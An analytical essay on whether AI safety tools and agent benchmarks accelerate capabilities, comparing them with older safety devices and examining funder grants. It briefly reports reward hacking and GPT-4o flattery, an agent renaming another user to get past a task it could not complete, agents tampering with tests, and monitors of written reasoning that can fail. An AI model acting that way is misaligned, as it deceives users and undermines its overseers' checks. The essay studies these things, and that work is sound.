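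RLHF has also provided real examples of the reward hacking that safety researchers had predicted, as models learned to produce answers their judges rated highly. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers. In Scale AI's test, the RLHF model wrote about 65% more than the supervised one. In a more serious case in 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

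Critics had worried that RLHF would hide such problems by teaching models to look good. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models without RLHF, or train a model with careless judges and have better judges check the result. The GPT-4o case partly supports both sides, because the training caused the flattery and made it easy to recognise.

This work may have contributed more to later AI systems than either man estimated. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* traces language models from ChatGPT to reasoning models in 2024 and coding agents in 2025. These newer systems depend less on human ratings, but developers still need ways to run reinforcement learning on very large language models. The OpenAI team built some of the first tools for that in 2018 and 2019. If those tools made later work faster, RLHF research sped up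 AI by more than its effect on ChatGPT. Nobody has measured this, and specialists such as Schulman might have built similar tools anyway.

### How agent tools compare

A funder who rejected research that raised benchmark scores would probably have approved RLHF, which left most scores about the same and lowered some. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". But RLHF also made language models more attractive to customers. A trace viewer could do the same for agents by making their work easier to check. A funder considering such a tool should therefore ask how much more people would use agents with it, as well as how much more the agents could do.

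When Christiano began, though, almost nobody was trying to sell products that depended on RLHF, so safety researchers could get years ahead. Few improvements to coding agents could give them such a lead today. RLHF in 2017 is a better comparison for a tool that serves a neglected need, such as training agents on work that has no automatic test.

RLHF gets attention because ChatGPT became famous, so it is a poor guide to how often safety research turns into a product. Somebody could estimate the rate by listing every safety method that OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017 and 2018 and counting how many were in a commercial product five years later.

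## Safety devices in older industries that led to more use

RLHF made language models somewhat safer and much more popular. Some older safety devices also made a dangerous activity more attractive, and there are accident counts for those cases.

Total harm is the harm from each use multiplied by the number of uses. Suppose drivers make 1,000 trips a year over a mountain pass and have 10 accidents. A new device halves the accidents per trip, but the pass now seems safe enough that drivers make 3,000 trips. They now have 15 accidents a year, even though each trip is twice as safe.

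More generally, if a device removes a fraction r of the harm per use and use grows g times, total harm changes by a factor of

(1 − r) × g.

Increased use can cancel a small safety improvement much more easily than a large one. If a device removes 10% of the harm per use, total harm rises if use grows by more than about 11%, while for a device that removes 90%, use would have to grow more than tenfold.

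The extra trips also have value, because people make them to see relatives or sell goods. If drivers understand the danger and bear all of it themselves, they are probably better off with 3,000 trips and 15 accidents than before. That is less clear if the accidents also injure people who live beside the road.

Drivers might instead make the same number of trips but drive faster. When people take more risk because an activity has become safer, researchers call it risk compensation.

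### The miners' safety lamp

Coal miners needed light, but a naked flame could ignite firedamp, the methane that seeps out of coal. In 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015) describes how the disaster led to an appeal to the chemist Humphry Davy, who found a remedy in late 1815. Davy surrounded the lamp's flame with fine wire gauze. Gas could burn inside the gauze, but the metal absorbed enough heat to stop the flame from igniting the gas outside.

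Davy's first design was partly a warning device. Thomas (2015), in *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world*, explains that the light was supposed to go out when the air became explosive, so that miners would leave and ventilate that part of the mine. The gauze lamp allowed them to stay. By June 1816 the colliery manager John Buddle had used it daily for over three months "in every variety of explosive mixture". He wrote to Davy that he was entirely satisfied with the lamp, and that the nation would obviously benefit from an invention that prolonged its coal supply.

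In 1829 a House of Lords committee asked Buddle whether the Davy lamp had reduced accidents from explosions. According to *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, he believed it had, but the average loss of life had stayed about the same over 34 years, and miners had used the lamp for slightly less than half of that time. He put this down to miners working mines they could not have worked without the lamp. Owners had also reopened old collieries. Before the lamp, the only alternative to a naked flame was the steel mill, a hand-worked device that gave little light, needed two people taking turns and could still cause an explosion. A simple Davy lamp cost five or six shillings.

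James reports that deaths per million tons of coal in the region rose steeply before 1815 and fell about as steeply afterwards. This is compatible with Buddle's account, because the number of deaths stays the same if deaths per ton halve and output doubles.

The evidence suggests that extra mining cancelled much of the lamp's benefit, but it does not suggest that the lamp increased total deaths. Deaths had been rising fast before 1815, so they might have kept rising without the lamp. Buddle also gave the committee no yearly figures, and as an early supporter of the lamp he had a reason to blame the new mines.

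The lamp may have caused some of the deaths. Davy knew that an air current of six or seven feet per second could blow the flame against the gauze and heat the gauze enough to ignite the gas. He warned users about this and later added shields. But in 1886, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, an MP asked about an explosion that had killed 38 people in a colliery that used Davy lamps, and said experiments had proved the lamp "utterly unsafe" in air moving faster than six feet per second. Stronger ventilation, which was meant to make mines safer, could therefore make an unshielded lamp more dangerous.

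Some mines were also run carelessly. After an explosion killed 95 people at Haswell colliery in 1844, the scientist Michael Faraday visited the mine and found that he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder near a naked candle.

### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Lamps were not randomly assigned to mines, so their effect is hard to separate from other changes. A German study of anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, came much closer to a proper experiment. The brakes had worked well in tests. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without them. The researchers wanted to test the theory that drivers accept a certain level of risk, and so become less careful when a device makes driving safer, until the risk returns to that level.

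The researchers collected data on accidents from 1981 to 1983 and on driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Vehicles with and without antilock brakes had about the same overall crash rate, as Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, but different types of crash. The crashes that the brakes apparently caused were less severe than those they prevented, so the total harm probably fell. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes, such as paying less attention because they felt safer.

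Other results were mixed. Canadian insurers received 9% fewer claims for cars with anti-lock brakes, but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total cost was almost unchanged (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00). A separate study of crashes reported to the police found a 6% to 8% reduction.

Evans, who worked for General Motors, compared seven of the company's models from the last year without anti-lock brakes and the first year with them. In data from five US states, the cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Perhaps these cars stopped sooner than the driver behind expected. If so, the brakes reduced one kind of crash but increased another without anyone choosing to take more risk.

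Some drivers may also have been unable to use the brakes properly. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and among women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. It suggested that differences in physical strength might be one reason. So a crash rate that doesn't improve isn't enough to show risk compensation. The Munich researchers had better evidence because they also studied how people drove.

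### Peltzman's claim about car safety rules

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument of this kind in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). He found evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" after the United States introduced safety rules for cars. Features such as seat belts make a crash less likely to kill the driver, who might then drive faster or less carefully. Peltzman concluded that more deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

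Later researchers mostly rejected the claim that the two effects cancelled out. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and required changes to car design substantially reduced deaths among the people inside. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. All these studies had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, and death rates change for many other reasons. Peltzman was probably right that drivers take more risks in safer cars, but he seems to have overestimated the effect.

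Head and neck restraints in motor racing were a clearer success. A 2010 study, quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, found that after NASCAR required drivers to wear them, accidents per race increased but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared.

The restraint protected drivers so well that even many more crashes could not cancel the benefit. It was also unlikely to lead to more races, whereas the lamp let mine owners open new mines. The study's result concerns injuries to drivers, though, and the additional accidents may have caused other harm.

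### Safety research when AI developers compete

A company, like a racing driver, may get ahead of its rivals by taking more risk. Robert Trager and four co-authors applied this idea to AI in a 2022 model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. In the model, a developer can build a more capable system by accepting a greater chance of disaster. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at any given level of capability. Developers can keep the extra safety or build something more capable at the old level of risk. If competition pushes all of them towards more capability, the safety benefit can disappear completely.

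Developers respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk only if they still have room to trade safety for capability. A developer that cares little about safety may already be building the most capable system it can. It has nothing to gain by taking more risk, so the improvement makes its system safer. Small improvements are least reliable at reducing risk among moderately careful developers, because those developers have been limiting capability for the sake of safety. Total risk can even rise in this model, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice because it depends on two restrictive assumptions. The improvement has to apply at every level of capability, and a particular mathematical formula has to determine who wins.

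*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds the same danger in a race between two states. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, knows its rival's level, and has some chance of moving up a level in each round. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race but also the most likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that reaches the third level can deploy the technology without risk.

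In one of their examples, the winner gets 0, the loser gets −0.3, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. One state starts at level two and the other at level one. A state has a 25% chance of gaining a level after each round, and deploying a weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. The table shows what happens when safety research reduces the risk of the most powerful version. The last column comes from solving the model for the safest pattern of behaviour that neither state would abandon on its own.

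| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead; if they draw level, both deploy weaker versions | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the other waits; if they draw level, both deploy their most powerful versions | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful versions immediately | 17% |
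| 5% | Both deploy their most powerful versions immediately | 5% |

Cutting the risk per attempt from 22% to 16% more than quadruples the overall chance of disaster. At 22% the states hold back, and one of them often reaches the safe third level before a disaster happens, but at 16% neither is willing to wait. Even at a 5% risk per attempt, the overall chance of disaster is slightly higher than at 22%.

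In this model, better safety therefore raises total risk when it persuades competitors to use a dangerous version they had been holding back, without making that version safe enough to justify its use. If they are already using it, any improvement lowers the risk. Competitors who are very hostile to each other are more likely to be using it already, because they will accept a higher risk to avoid losing.

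The sudden jumps arise partly because the states have so few versions to choose from. The model also assumes that the states estimate the risks correctly and respond to them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) casts some doubt on this assumption. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in three versions of a game, each with a different maximum risk. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the size of the risk. If AI developers behaved the same way, making systems safer would not tempt them to take more risk, and most of the benefit would remain.

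Companies with professional risk assessors may respond more to danger than people playing a game. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh that supports the original concern. In the model, two companies can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

### What carries over to agent tools

A company that trusts its agents more may give them more work. If a new monitor halves the share of runs in which an agent does something harmful, and the company triples the number of runs as a result, the total harm rises by half, as it did on the mountain pass. But if the company was going to triple the runs anyway, the monitor halves the harm that would otherwise have occurred.

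For ordinary coding, the second case seems more likely. Businesses already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on coding agents, and the lack of a better trace viewer is not stopping them. The lamp is a closer comparison for a tool that persuades companies to give agents work they had previously refused to give them, such as making unsupervised changes to a hospital's or a bank's live systems. That work could be more dangerous than what agents did before, in which case counting runs would understate the increase in risk.

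The lamp's problem with air currents also has a counterpart in agent monitoring. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning may work well until developers train the agent in a way that makes the reasoning less informative. If the company has given the agent wider permissions because of the monitor, the failure will do more damage than it would have under the old permissions.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version of a technology safer, so that states choose it over a more powerful one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, similarly recommends improving the performance of safer AI designs so that developers lose less by choosing them. This supports Christiano's preference for agents that work in readable steps. A scaffold that makes those agents competitive could reduce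 risk even though it raises their capability. It would do less good if it improved less readable agents just as much, because developers would have no new reason to prefer the readable ones.

Tools that make all AI research cheaper are more like a fall in the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers and finds that cheaper inputs can help or harm safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. If automation helps capability research more than safety research, as the early-2026 forecast predicted, cheaper research would probably harm safety.

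*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a different way for safety work to backfire. If safeguards are optional and slow companies down, only careful companies will adopt them, and reckless ones may take the lead. The commercial value of agent tools helps here, because even a reckless company might install a monitor that saves its engineers time. American railways had a similar reason to adopt better brakes and couplers in the late nineteenth century, since these made freight trains more productive as well as safer, according to *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. But commercial value did not guarantee quick adoption. Air brakes spread much more slowly to freight trains than to passenger trains, as Usselman (1984) explains in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*.

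The older cases are a better guide to everyday failures of AI agents than to catastrophes. Agents delete files and break websites often enough for companies to count the incidents, and the companies pay for much of the damage themselves. Mine owners could likewise learn from one explosion and fit better lamps before the next. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they would have no second chance, and most of those harmed would have had no say in how companies used it. The benefits of extra use would then do much less to justify a higher total risk.

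For everyday failures, a company could repeat the Munich study by giving a new monitor to a random half of its teams. It would need to record the harm per run, how many tasks each team gave its agents, and what permissions each team granted them. Suppose teams with the monitor had 40% less harm per run and ran their agents 30% more often. Their total harm would fall by 22%, since 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78. If they ran their agents 80% more often, total harm would rise by 8%.

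## How funders have justified grants for agent benchmarks and tools

A funder usually has to decide whether to support a tool before the tool exists. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks that measure how well language-model agents can do consequential real-world work. It closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. It published its reasons, the kinds of project it would refuse and a survey of people who might have objected, so outsiders can compare what it expected with what the grants produced.

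### What the 2023 call paid for

Open Philanthropy wanted to help settle a disagreement between experts who expected agents to outperform human professionals at nearly all tasks within five to twenty years and others who expected a modest effect on a few industries. Most benchmarks at the time tested how accurately a chatbot answers self-contained questions. The few that tested agents mostly used games or small web tasks, so even a perfect score would have been consistent with either view.

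Open Philanthropy asked for tasks from real professions, with the hardest taking a human expert at least a few hours. It preferred scores that would rise gradually as agents improved, because a sudden jump gives little warning. It hoped the results would help researchers predict when agents could replace people in common jobs, cause large-scale destruction or greatly speed up AI research, so that policymakers could set safety requirements in time.

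Open Philanthropy would not pay for better agent designs, and gave Toolformer, ReAct and Reflexion, the three papers often seen as the origin of modern agents, as examples of work it would refuse. But applicants had to run at least one agent on their new tasks, and Open Philanthropy accepted that some of them would improve the agent while doing so. It also refused proposals to test whether agents turn down harmful requests or have good values. The money went to measuring ability, and any benefit to safety depended on how people used the measurements.

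Open Philanthropy acknowledged that such benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI. It considered this risk real but smaller than the benefit.

### The survey before the call

Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, wanted to check that her judgement was not an outlier. She worried about the unilateralist's curse, the problem Conjecture's staff described in which the most optimistic group goes ahead even if the others object.

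In late summer 2023, Cotra sent a survey to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She told them she expected work on agent benchmarks to bring superhuman AI sooner, but she thought two benefits outweighed this. Better tests could convince people that powerful AI was near, if that was true, and they would make it possible to require precautions once AI reached a given level of ability.

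Of the 30 people who answered, 11 thought the call would be positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 liking the idea immediately and 11 feeling torn.

Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He thought there was a good chance that tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security, and that even accurate tests might not help because nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities arrived. He would have preferred to see the effort go into hard limits on AI capability, though he thought tests could help people set and enforce them.

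Habryka leaned positive, but said a lot depended on how much research on advanced agents the money would fund or encourage. He thought spending $5 million on training leading models in many game environments would be bad, but that training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably good overall.

The survey is strong evidence that most of the people Cotra consulted would not have stopped the call. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, only 18 of the 47 would have been against it. It is weaker evidence that the call was a good idea. The respondents came from one field and had read many of the same arguments, so they could easily have shared the same mistake. Some were also close to the funder. Those who agreed to be named included Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, and Christiano, who is married to Cotra. (Cotra disclosed the marriage and said that ARC Evals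 could not apply because of it.)

The question also did not cover other uses of the money. One respondent who answered "positive" still saw about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to work on. Respondents were also judging a plan, months before Open Philanthropy chose the recipients. Cotra's successors could send the same 47 people a list of the grants and resulting papers and ask whether these matched what they had approved.

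### Two recipients who also build agents

Open Philanthropy gave $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark project led by Karthik Narasimhan. It also gave $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University, where Graham Neubig's team would test agents on web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants.

In 2024 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Narasimhan and Neubig also develop agents. Narasimhan described his goal as building intelligent agents. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind the open-source coding agent OpenDevin, now called OpenHands. One reader thought the Carnegie Mellon grant seemed to fund that agent directly.

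Open Philanthropy staff member Max Nadeau answered this objection in a webinar for applicants, before the funder chose the recipients. Nadeau said that researchers would often have to put some effort into building a capable agent to show accurately what existing models could do, but expected most of the effort to go into measuring performance, not increasing it.

A commenter who partly defended the grants thought it could be right to fund the helpful part of someone's work even if they also do harmful work. The grant might subsidise the harmful work, but it might also draw the recipient's attention away from it. Funders can also tell fairly easily whether a benchmark is good. The commenter expected little acceleration of capabilities, because developers without this benchmark would aim at a comparable one, and thought the public would learn something it otherwise wouldn't. The commenter was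 still mildly sceptical and suspected that most projects of this kind turn out underwhelming.

The expected difference between developers and the public is less certain than it seems, because if developers already have a comparable benchmark, the public can already read its scores. People learn most from a new benchmark when it covers work that nobody has measured, but such a benchmark also gives developers a new target. By this reasoning, people could learn more from the Carnegie Mellon project than from another test of bug-fixing, but the project could also do more to steer developers.

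Another commenter hoped the grants would make AI safety more attractive to academics. The commenter thought the two grants, totaling about $1.6 million, would almost certainly be worth it if they led ten more people to work on safety within a year, but probably not if they led only one.

### What the grants produced

The grant did not pay for Princeton's original agent, SWE-agent. The SWE-agent paper by Yang and colleagues acknowledges support from Oracle and the US National Science Foundation. It appeared in May 2024, the same month the grant was awarded, according to Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*.

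*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) acknowledges Open Philanthropy's funding. It describes a benchmark of 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects that involve something visual, such as a chart or the layout of a web page. The team made two new versions of SWE-agent for these tasks. One checked JavaScript edits for errors, and the other could also browse the web, take screenshots and view images. The table shows the share of tasks that each version solved.

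| Version of SWE-agent | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| With JavaScript checks | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| With JavaScript checks, browser and images | 12.2% | 11.4% |

Nadeau's expectation seems right here. The researchers did some work on the agent to test it fairly, and it ended up about as capable as before.

The Carnegie Mellon team built a simulated software company with shared files, a chat system and colleagues played by a language model. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes 175 tasks that took 20 people about 3,000 hours to create. The best model completed 30.3% of them. Most of the tests used two numbered releases of OpenHands, which was existing agent software, so the paper gives little evidence that the grant paid for a better agent.

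The tests also revealed behaviour that matters for safety. One agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to question, so it changed another user's name to that person's. Xu and colleagues also found that agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial tasks that people often find easier. They suspected this was partly because well-known benchmarks such as SWE-bench had led developers to concentrate on coding. If they are right, their own benchmark could lead developers to concentrate on office work.

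A later project is harder to reconcile with the call. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) thank Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, without specifying which grant contributed. Their software introduces faults into a working program and keeps those that make a test fail. It produced 50,000 training tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human labour. The team then recorded Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving some of these tasks and trained a smaller open model on 5,016 of the recordings. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 33.4 percentage points to 40.2%.

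The team released the tasks, traces and trained models to encourage stronger open-source agents. The same paper introduces a 300-task benchmark covering nine more programming languages, which fits the call much better, but the call's rules would have excluded a proposal for the training data alone. Habryka's threshold of about $1 million would not have applied to that data, because it cost too little to produce.

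Testing and training also overlap in a project at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave Koushik Sen's team there $739,866 for a benchmark using a framework that turns software projects into test environments. Sen also co-authored R2E-Gym, a set of environments for training coding agents. The two kinds of work need much the same skills and software, though Sen's involvement in both doesn't show that the grant paid for R2E-Gym.

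### Who used the results

Developers did use SWE-smith. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on the same 5,016 traces. Working as an agent with one attempt at each task, the model then solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

However, Moonshot's earlier training deserves most of the credit. The company had already taught the model to find bugs, repair them and write tests, using about 150 billion tokens of data followed by reinforcement learning. After that training, 100 of the traces were enough to match the best score that the model reached without it using all 5,016. Moonshot could probably have collected 100 traces itself within days.

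Other training data was available. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compares SWE-smith with SWE-Gym, an older and much smaller collection, and finds SWE-smith slightly less effective. In the SWE-smith paper, Yang and colleagues had found the opposite using about 500 traces from each. Either way, a newer collection soon did far better, raising one model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%. SWE-smith probably sped up the progress of open coding agents a little, but it is hard to argue that it did so by much.

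Nvidia used the recipients' agents more directly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training data made with several scaffolds, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on software tasks inside OpenHands, which Nvidia modified to imitate the tools of Claude Code and Codex. The critic was therefore right that both recipients build agents that help companies train models, but these grants did not produce either agent. To hold the grants responsible, the critic would have to show that the money freed the recipients to improve their agents sooner.

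Developers and researchers have also used the benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 59.0% on SWE-bench Multimodal, where the best system in 2024 scored 12.2%. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on the simulated company to test agents that must choose among a large number of tools. Neither use shows that a developer trained a model to score well on the benchmark, although either benchmark would make that possible.

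The clearest use for safety came from other grants under the same call. Open Philanthropy gave $2,937,000 to Stanford University and $2,077,350 to New York University, both to measure what agents can do in cybersecurity. According to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, by early 2025 British and American government institutes had used benchmarks funded through the call to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These benchmarks included Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research.

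### Coordinal's proposal to automate safety research

Coordinal Research, a new nonprofit, asked for money in 2025 on different grounds. It was building Seed, a tool that helps researchers turn an idea into a detailed plan and starting code. A second system would take a plan, read earlier work, run the experiments and write a report. Coordinal had collected more than 400 open questions in AI safety for this system and was spending roughly $100 on each reasonably sized research task.

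Companies and academics were already building similar systems. Coordinal wanted to keep capability researchers from adopting them much faster than safety researchers did. It expected safety teams to need time to fit such tools into their work, so it preferred starting too early to starting too late.

Coordinal promised to keep its core infrastructure private and to admit only alignment researchers it had vetted, so as to avoid helping capability research. It would publish the resulting papers, findings, benchmarks and code. The proposal gave no criteria for the vetting and no way for anyone outside Coordinal to check it. Coordinal also offered to share access to a demonstration with people who contacted it privately.

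Coordinal had raised its first $10,000 when it shared the proposal on a forum. At $100 per task, that would have paid for about 100 tasks, with nothing left for salaries. Coordinal hoped to use early results to persuade larger funders within three months. Large companies soon pursued the same idea with far more computing power, and by April 2026 Anthropic was publishing results from its own automated alignment researchers. A small private system could therefore offer safety researchers an advantage only if it did something the companies' systems didn't, or served people who had no access to them.

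### What the justifications would have to show

Open Philanthropy argued that benchmarks would improve measurement, which requires their scores to be roughly right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which Open Philanthropy partly funded, examines ten widely used agent benchmarks and finds flaws that can distort an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms, enough to make an agent that solves 20% of the tasks appear to solve 40%. A policymaker who relied on such a score would be worse informed than one who knew that no good test existed.

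Somebody must also act on the scores. The government tests show that officials wanted the benchmarks, but not that anyone delayed a release or added a safeguard because of the results. Without such a case, Soares's objection that nobody has a plan for bad news remains unanswered. A funder could partly address it by asking officials, before paying for a benchmark, what score would make them act differently.

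To support its first argument, which was about equal adoption, Coordinal would have to show that safety researchers lag behind because they lack a suitable tool. Suppose agents make capability teams twice as fast and safety teams only 1.2 times as fast. If safety teams can't afford the computing power, money for computing would help them more than a new scaffold. If they haven't had time to learn the tools, training would help more. If their results are harder to check, as the early-2026 forecast of research speed-ups assumed, they would gain less even with the same tools.

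Justifying a grant by restricted access requires different evidence. Keeping a tool private prevents it from accelerating capability research only if it is better than what capability researchers can already use. But a much better tool is more tempting to copy, and published code and papers may reveal how it works. A private scaffold that runs on a commercial model also sends its prompts to the company that sells the model. Coordinal would therefore need both a list of approved users and an agreement on how that company may use the data.

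These justifications are hard to combine in one project. Publishing a benchmark informs the most people but also makes it easier to train on. Strict vetting of users protects a research tool but excludes some of the safety researchers the tool is meant to help catch up. It also leaves fewer people to notice when the tool produces convincing but wrong results.

### How the conditions changed after 2023

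Open Philanthropy addressed some of these problems in its 2025 call. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, according to its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*. It no longer asked for tests of consequential work in general, but for benchmarks of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, adapting to hostile environments, undermining human oversight and hacking. Ideally, the hardest tasks would take world-class experts several days.

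Open Philanthropy said it preferred tests of hacking to tests of general coding skill, a criterion the Princeton project would probably have struggled to meet. Designers had to keep a representative set of tasks private and compare agents' scores on the private and public tasks. Open Philanthropy also offered to fund guidance on how to disclose results without turning dangerous abilities into targets.

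The narrower focus still leaves a risk of acceleration, and may increase it when a benchmark measures how well AI can automate AI research. People urgently need to know when AI can do this, but companies also have strong commercial reasons to improve that ability, as Open Philanthropy noted. A good public benchmark for it could therefore do more harm than one for accounting. Keeping some tasks private protects the accuracy of the scores, but developers can still train on the public ones.

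A critic of the 2025 call argued that companies' safety frameworks were "safety-washing" and that nobody could base a decision on tests like Cybench. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that companies were not the main audience and that voluntary frameworks should not decide these matters in the long term. The staff member wrote that the tests gave some evidence about the risks but would have to become harder and more robust before people could rely on them. This claim is more modest than the 2023 hope that benchmarks would give policymakers a robust scientific consensus.

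Some smaller funders explain much less in public. In 2026, grantmaking.ai was making awards of $10,000 to $50,000 through Manifund, a website for charitable grants. One award of $17,800 supports research on the theory of how neural networks work internally, using automation and formal verification. In its comments on grants, the fund mostly just names whoever recommended them, and it sets no conditions there on who may use the results. Private agreements may include such conditions, but outsiders could not check whether recipients follow them.

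## Tests for a proposed tool, applied to three examples

A funder can turn the disagreements about agent tooling into questions for an applicant. Three invented proposals show how much the answers can differ. A university group wants to build and publish a better general scaffold for coding agents. A nonprofit wants to build a free, open-source trace viewer. A small team wants to build a system that plans and runs safety experiments, available only to safety researchers it approves.

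### Seven questions for an applicant

1. Which safety problem does the tool remove? The answer should name a failure that people can't catch or fix today, and explain why the companies that sell agents won't deal with it themselves. The nonprofit could say, for example, that reviewers miss a third of the runs in which an agent tampers with a test. "People will understand agents better" is too vague, because it would justify almost any scaffold.

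2. How much sooner does the capability gain come? The applicant should list who else is building something similar and give a range of dates for when they might finish. Applicants can easily let themselves off here. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire about how research affects catastrophic risk, and answered it for one of their own projects, a set of 25 text games that test whether agents behave morally. They admitted that the team had made a popular software library run GPT-2 faster, which helps capability research. But they left the relevant box unticked because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. They were probably right, but a funder should check such claims with somebody outside the project.

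3. Who will adopt it first? Large companies already have trace viewers, so a free one may help small safety groups most. A free scaffold is more likely to go first to start-ups that sell agents. The applicant could name the first ten expected users, and the funder could ask them what they use now.

4. Will people use the traces to catch failures or to raise scores? The design gives some evidence. A viewer that comes with ready-made searches for tampering, and sends an alarm to someone who can stop the agent, is more likely to improve safety than one that mainly charts cost and success rates.

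5. Will wider deployment cancel the gain? The applicant should say what new work companies would give their agents because of the tool, since people often take more risk once an activity seems safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika's answers for a method of finding hidden triggers in neural networks mention that reliable detection could lead armed forces to trust AI more.

6. What release terms apply, and who enforces them? Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, asks researchers who withhold material to list what they are withholding, explain why, say who can get access and how, and state when they will reconsider. The team with the restricted tool should also name someone outside the team who can inspect the list of users and cut one off.

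7. What result would show that the project was a mistake? The applicant should answer before the money arrives. The nonprofit could agree to stop adding features if, after a year, users had made most of their changes to raise scores. Someone independent should check the result, which seems to be rare in this field. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so few of them the true share could be as high as 28%.

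A funder shouldn't average the answers, because one answer can change others. For example, if nobody enforces the terms on a restricted tool, the tool is effectively open, and the answers about timing and adoption change too.

### Whether a safety score measures capability

An applicant's promise to raise an agent's score on a safety benchmark is weak evidence of safety if more capable models score higher anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. One cause it lists is that researchers describe their work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers.

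They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that best captured the differences between the models. This sum, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

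| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, a task used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
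| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people write to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

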